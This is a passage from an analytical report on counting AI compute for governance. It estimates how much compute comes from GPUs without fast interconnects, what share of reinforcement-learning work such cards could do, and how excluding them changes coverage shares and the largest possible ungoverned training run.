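| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 800 | 1,935 | 3,350 |
| Connection between chips (GB/s, both directions) | 64 | 392 | 400 |
| Price per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar per hour (GB/s) | 3,600 | 2,900 | 1,700 |

A pool of 16 BI-V150s and 16 Ascends generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s made generation faster but produced fewer tokens per dollar. The system moved long attempts to the H800s, whose fast memory helps most when a chip has a lot of earlier text to read. H800s also did all the model updates.

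Li and colleagues tested these mixed pools only with an 8-billion-parameter model, each copy of which ran on a pair of BI-V150s. Six ways of scheduling the work led to similar scores, but they did not compare models trained on mixed and uniform hardware. Yan and colleagues measured speed and cost but not quality. The missing comparison matters because Senghaas and colleagues found that the software that generates text and the software that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, and that this can make a run fail after several days. Mixing chips could make these differences larger.

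### Why large models favour fast links

A frontier model is too large for one card, so several cards must share each copy and exchange data for every token. PCIe is fast enough for this when the model is dense and of moderate size. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's design can run on four RTX PRO 6000s with 96 GB of memory each. Its weights take up 140 GB, and the stored data for 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each takes up another 210 GB. Reading all this from memory takes about 55 milliseconds for each new token. Exchanging results between the cards adds about 4 milliseconds over PCIe Gen5, plus perhaps 5 more for the fixed delays of 160 exchanges. NVLink would therefore save at most about 15 per cent of the time.

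Large mixture-of-experts models are harder to run on these cards. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB and just fits on eight RTX PRO 6000s. The remaining memory holds about 130 attempts of 10,000 tokens at once. Each token uses only eight of the 256 routed experts in a layer, but generating one token for each attempt uses nearly all of them, so the cards must read almost the whole model to produce about 130 tokens.

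If many cards share one copy of the model, each card reads only a few experts and uses them for many more attempts. The table gives rough upper limits, assuming 32 attempts per card in the larger groups and no overlap between reading memory and exchanging data.

| Cards sharing one copy of DeepSeek-V3 | Tokens per second per card |
|---|---|
| 8 in one server | 270 |
| 64, joined by a 400 Gb/s network | 1,100 |
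| 64, if all had NVLink at H100 speed | 1,500 |

Sharing the model among more cards raises output fourfold, and replacing the network with NVLink adds about another 40 per cent. The estimate ignores fixed delays, and including them would increase NVLink's advantage, while overlapping exchanges between cards with other work would reduce it. For a model like this, small isolated nodes are at a much greater disadvantage than cards without NVLink on a fast network.

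Fast links also help each attempt finish sooner, which matters because every RL step builds on earlier ones. But asynchronous RL can tolerate slow generation. INTELLECT-3's developers discarded attempts that spanned more than eight versions of the model, a span of about 12,000 seconds. An attempt of the maximum length, 65,536 tokens, could finish within that time at only 5.5 tokens per second. Faster generation is still better, because slower steps make the whole run longer.

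### How much of training could unlinked chips do?

The answer depends on how much compute goes to RL, which developers rarely publish. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually full account for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. RL took 17 per cent of the GPU-hours, including experiments and failed runs but not generating synthetic training data.

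RL's share could be higher at the frontier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that RL's best share rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the figures.

In INTELLECT-3, about three-quarters of the RL servers generated attempts. Applying that proportion to different RL shares gives the part of training that unlinked chips might take over:

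| RL's share of training compute | Share spent generating attempts |
|---|---|
| 17% (Olmo 3) | 13% |
| 28% (largest model in the small-scale study) | 21% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 38% |

Synthetic data would add to this. It is even easier to generate on separate machines, because the model's weights don't change along the way. Olmo 3's developers generated their synthetic data on older AMD chips in a different cluster from the one they used for training. Morrison and colleagues' emissions figures imply that this took about 17 per cent of the project's energy. Generating the synthetic data and the RL attempts together probably accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing behind Olmo 3.

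How easily unlinked cards could do this work depends on the size of the model:

| Model | Weights (GB) | RTX PRO 6000s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 16 bits | 64 | 1 |
| 70 billion, 16 bits | 140 | 2 |
| INTELLECT-3, 16 bits | 212 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8 bits | 671 | 7 |
| LongCat-2.0, 8 bits | 1,600 | 17 |

One server of unlinked cards could generate attempts at a reasonable speed for models of up to roughly 100 billion parameters, even if the server were connected over the internet. For models with several hundred billion parameters or more, a developer would want dozens of cards on a fast network, and nobody has published a test of unlinked cards at that size. If frontier developers divide their compute roughly as these examples suggest, unlinked cards could do between an eighth and two-fifths of the work, but developers would still need other chips for pre-training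 and for updating the weights.

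## How much does the exclusion change the measured share of governed compute?

Server cards without scale-up links probably make up about 2 per cent of the compute in the best public total, so excluding them would barely change most coverage shares, even though they can do some of the work of building a frontier model. A stricter exclusion that also drops eight-GPU servers would remove at least a fifth of the total.

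### What the published total already leaves out

The best public total is Epoch AI's count of flagship AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raised the total from January's figure of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) to roughly 20 million for sales up to the end of 2025.

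Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over a year. At that rate, total capacity would grow from 20 million H100e in December 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

These figures already apply much of the exclusion, because Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards and Nvidia's professional and automotive chips. Gaming cards are the only group of poorly linked chips that could be very large.

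Rounding sales of L40 server cards down to zero doesn't remove them from the total. Epoch AI works out chip numbers by splitting Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue among the flagship chips and dividing by their prices, so any revenue from L40s is counted as extra H100s.

One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. The model would count those sales as 65,000 to 98,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's average H100 price for that year of about $30,700. If the cards were L40Ss at an assumed $8,000 each, the sales would represent 250,000 to 375,000 cards, with a combined speed of about 90,000 to 140,000 H100e. The model's total would therefore be roughly right, but it would count cards without NVLink as chips that have it.

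The same would happen to RTX PRO server cards if Nvidia books their sales as data-centre revenue. An analyst who applied the exclusion to Epoch AI's data by chip name would find almost nothing to remove, even though some of the compute comes from unlinked cards.

Epoch AI also omits other companies' accelerators, such as Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia and Intel's Gaudi. It thinks these together are likely to be less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. Even 5 per cent would be about a million H100e, more than the likely number of unlinked server cards.

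### How many poorly linked chips remain

Epoch AI gives no sales figures for the L40S or the RTX PRO 6000, so the estimates below are scenarios that start from the 2023 forecast. At the assumed prices of $8,000 per L40S and $10,000 per RTX PRO 6000, a billion dollars buys about 46,000 H100e of L40Ss or 50,000 H100e of RTX PRO 6000s.

If sales of such cards stayed at $2 billion to $3 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, buyers got 280,000 to 420,000 H100e, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 20 million. Those sales would have made up 2 to 3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue since early 2022.

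The gap between Epoch AI's revenue estimate and Nvidia's sales figure suggests an upper limit on L40S sales. Epoch AI's model attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, which belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion by October 2025. If L40S sales explained the whole $26 billion difference, they would amount to 1.2 million H100e, or 6 per cent of the total. But Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that L40 sales came close to even $20 billion, and rounding, server parts and software could explain much of the difference.

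Sales of unlinked cards would have to be very large in 2026 to keep up with other chips. Ten billion dollars' worth would add about 500,000 H100e, while the growth rate above implies that the whole stock will grow by about 30 million. Actual sales figures for 2025 and 2026 could change these estimates, but sales would have to be several times higher than assumed to change the total much.

Some Hopper GPUs also came as PCIe cards, which can link to only one or three neighbours. If these cards were 2 to 10 per cent of the 4 million, and each had three-quarters of an H100's speed, they would add 60,000 to 300,000 H100e. The 2 to 10 per cent share is also an assumption.

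The amount that the exclusion removes depends heavily on which test an analyst uses:

| Version of the exclusion | Chips removed | H100e removed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port test | L40S-class cards | 0.3–0.4 million | 1–2% |
| Speed test at 300 GB/s | L40S-class cards, TPU v5e, A800, H800 | 0.9–1.0 million | 4–5% |
| Domain test, eight chips or more | L40S-class cards, PCIe Hoppers | 0.3–0.7 million | 2–4% |
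| Domain test, nine chips or more | L40S-class cards, all Hoppers | At least 4.3 million | At least 21% |

Some of the figures for the speed test come from Epoch AI's quarterly data. Google acquired about 2.3 million TPU v5e chips by the end of 2024, or about 450,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Chinese buyers got about 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s before the United States restricted those chips. The speed test therefore removes more compute in well-linked chips than in the cards it is meant to exclude.

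The figure in the last row is large because nearly all Hoppers are in servers with eight GPUs or fewer. It is incomplete because a minimum of nine chips would also exclude Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers and most of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs.

### How far 72-chip racks dominate

To support its claim that 72-GPU racks dominate Blackwell sales, Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of them a week by April 2025. At $2 million to $3 million per rack, a quarter's worth would cost $26 billion to $39 billion, compared with Nvidia's total data-centre revenue of $41 billion in the following quarter.

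Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. The count probably includes some GPUs in eight-GPU servers, because Epoch AI's sales model doesn't separate them out.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is only starting to arrive. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts expected Rubin sales in the next quarter at about 20 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

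The choice of test will matter less as racks make up more of the stock. Four million Hoppers were 20 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 but would be 8 per cent of a stock of 50 million.

### Well-linked chips in small sites

The installation test would also remove well-linked servers that stand alone in offices and universities. Ownership figures give a rough ceiling on their share of compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. About 10 per cent of compute has gone to China, and xAI had about 3 per cent.

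That leaves roughly 16 per cent, or about 3 million H100e, for smaller cloud companies, other firms, governments and universities outside China. Some of this is in large clusters, such as those CoreWeave rents out, so isolated servers must account for much less than 3 million H100e. A better estimate would need records of individual sites.

### What happens to the coverage share

An example with invented numbers shows how the exclusion can raise coverage. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, and a scheme governs 60 of them, all well linked. Of the 40 ungoverned units, 20 are well linked and 20 are poorly linked.

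| Weight given to poorly linked chips | Total | Coverage share | Ungoverned stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Two-thirds | 93 | 64% | 33 |
| Half | 90 | 67% | 30 |
| One-third | 87 | 69% | 27 |
| Zero (the exclusion) | 80 | 75% | 20 |

The scheme governs the same 60 units in every row, but the exclusion raises its coverage by 15 points and halves the ungoverned stock.

The effect is large in this example because a fifth of the compute is poorly linked. If all poorly linked chips are ungoverned and make up a fraction p of total compute, the exclusion multiplies coverage by 1/(1 − p). Coverage of 60 per cent would rise to 61 per cent if p were 2 per cent, and to 64 per cent if p were 6 per cent.

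The effect on a real scheme would be similarly small. If a scheme bound the five large companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and every L40S-class card belonged to someone else, the exclusion would raise coverage to about 72 per cent. If the excluded cards totalled the ceiling of 1.2 million H100e, coverage would rise to just under 76 per cent. The change would be smaller if the five companies own some of the cards.

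A speed test could even lower coverage. It would remove Google's TPU v5es from both the governed compute and the total, and that alone would reduce the scheme's coverage from 71 to about 70 per cent.

Deciding whom the scheme binds matters far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it:

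| Developer | Compute used (H100e) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together, these developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31 per cent of the 20 million. A scheme that bound only them would cover less than half as much compute as one that bound the five big owners, however an analyst counted unlinked cards.

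The measured share also depends on whether analysts count chips sold or chips in operation. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two. If inspectors had confirmed 10 million H100e in operation, coverage would be 50 per cent of the chips sold but 63 to 83 per cent of those running.

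Smuggling is another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Its *AI Chip Owners* leaves these chips out of its figures for China but includes them in the world total, because Nvidia received revenue for them, so the data must assign them to other owners. If an analyst counts them as governed because their first buyer was governed, coverage will be up to 3 points too high, which is probably a larger error than the exclusion would cause.

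### Why the ungoverned stock matters more

A coverage share does not reveal how large a model someone could train outside the scheme. That depends on the amount of ungoverned compute, which a simple formula converts into a possible training run:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose an ungoverned developer has 100,000 H100e and trains for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation, a little below the 41 per cent that Meta achieved. Using the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

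100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

If poor links make training three times less efficient, the result is 1 × 10²⁶. A threefold penalty is severe for cards in one building, where the earlier estimates for dense models suggested a loss of about a third. It is closer to the estimated penalty for spreading a run over more than a hundred small sites.

Using the 8-bit peak would double the result only if utilisation stayed the same. DeepSeek achieved 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak, which suggests that 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak is a more reasonable assumption.

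Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Leading developers have probably done larger runs since. The earlier extrapolation from late 2024 gives about 2 × 10²⁷ operations for today's largest runs. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at Epoch AI's growth rate of roughly fivefold a year gives about 5 × 10²⁷. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match each run in 100 days.

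| Run to match | Operations | H100e needed | H100e needed with a threefold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 | 38,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 170,000 | 500,000 |
| Today's largest, lower estimate | 2 × 10²⁷ | 670,000 | 2 million |
| Today's largest, higher estimate | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 million | 5 million |

One owner with 100,000 H100e of unlinked cards could therefore train a model with more compute than Llama 3.1-405B used, even with the penalty, but would fall well short of today's frontier. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take about 270,000 L40Ss or 200,000 RTX PRO 6000s, which would cost roughly $2 billion at the assumed prices. All the L40S-class cards sold by the end of 2025 might together perform 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations with the penalty, but they have many owners.

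The median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, is more worrying. A developer using all of it at 35 per cent utilisation could match the lower estimate for today's largest runs. But smugglers have presumably sold the chips to many buyers, so the formula gives an upper limit on the size of any one run.

If the coverage share stays fixed, the largest possible ungoverned run also grows each year as the world's stock of chips grows. A scheme with 95 per cent coverage would have left 1 million H100e ungoverned at the end of 2025, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e, the same coverage would leave 2.5 million ungoverned, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

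The share is still useful for judging whether ungoverned developers could overtake governed ones. At 95 per cent coverage, governed owners have 19 times as much compute as everyone else, whatever the total. But if the concern is that anyone could train a model above some level of capability, a large governed stock doesn't prevent that.

Comparing whole stocks can also make ungoverned developers look weaker than they are. By the formula, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. But in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. An ungoverned developer with no customers could put a much larger share of its chips into one run, although it would probably use them less well if it ran fewer experiments.

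### Alternatives to a yes-or-no rule

An analyst could instead count poorly linked chips at a discount that reflects their measured loss of efficiency. This would require testing the same model on linked and unlinked chips, with well-tuned software on both. Few such tests exist, so the analyst would have to take the weight from the earlier estimates: about two-thirds for a dense model over PCIe, about half for a mixture-of-experts model, and a third or less for many small sites. In the invented example, coverage ranges from 64 to 69 per cent across these weights.

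A single weight could mislead because the loss from slow links depends on the model, the software and the size of the run. Discounting only the worst-linked chips would also be inconsistent, since eight-GPU servers train some models about a third more slowly than 72-GPU racks. Suppose unlinked cards count for a third of their compute and eight-GPU servers for two-thirds. If those servers hold half of the governed chips in the example and all of the well-linked ungoverned ones, governed compute falls to 50 units and the total to 70. Coverage is then 71 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when only the unlinked cards are discounted.

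Epoch AI has done something similar for inference. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. But an index designed for inference would weight these factors wrongly for pre-training, so an analyst would need a separate index for each kind of work.

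Another option is to publish separate totals by link class, for example racks, eight-chip servers, small linked groups and single cards. Readers could then combine the classes to suit their question, and no one would have to choose a weight. This requires sales figures for each form of each chip, but Epoch AI's data group the H100 with the H200 and the B200 with the B100, and the revenue method includes L40 sales in the H100 figures.

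The data allow a rough split for Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that it sold 210,000 H100e of Ascend 910Bs and 500,000 H100e of 910Cs over 2024 and 2025. The 910Bs mostly belong in the eight-chip class, and the 910Cs belong in the rack class if they are in CloudMatrix systems. But class totals measure sales and don't show what customers built. Quoting only the top class's total would apply the exclusion implicitly.

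A memory criterion would classify chips by memory bandwidth or capacity instead of links. The simplest version counts only chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Epoch AI found that AI chips took over 90 per cent of HBM production in 2025, so analysts could check chip totals against the output of a few memory makers. This rule would leave out the L40S and RTX PRO 6000, which use ordinary graphics memory, so it would have much the same faults as the port test.

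Weighting chips by memory bandwidth would keep these cards in the total but count others far more heavily. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, which equal only 144,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but about 1.15 million by memory bandwidth. The larger figure is a reasonable guide to how fast H20s can generate text, but it would overstate their pre-training capacity eightfold.

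Memory capacity is more relevant to training in small nodes, because each node or group of nodes must hold a full copy of the model. An analyst could count only sites with enough memory for a model of a given size. That would require data on individual sites, and owners of smaller sites could still split a model across several sites.

The last option is to report a range, counting poorly linked chips at full weight at one end and at zero at the other. This requires only two totals and no decision about efficiency. In the invented example, coverage would be 60 to 75 per cent and the ungoverned stock 20 to 40 units. For the scheme that binds the five big owners, coverage would be 71 to 72 per cent, or up to 76 per cent if L40S sales were at their ceiling.

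Such a range could look more complete than it is, because it covers only the disagreement about links. It leaves out the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips, whose 90 per cent intervals mostly span a factor of two. If the estimate of unlinked cards is too low, the range will also be too narrow. The midpoint has no special meaning, since using it amounts to choosing a weight near one-half without evidence.

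The range is more informative when applied to the possible training run. For unlinked cards totaling 100,000 H100e, it runs from zero to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a threefold penalty gives 1 × 10²⁶. Even a crude estimate of the penalty therefore narrows the range considerably, and zero, the value implied by the exclusion, is the least plausible value in it.
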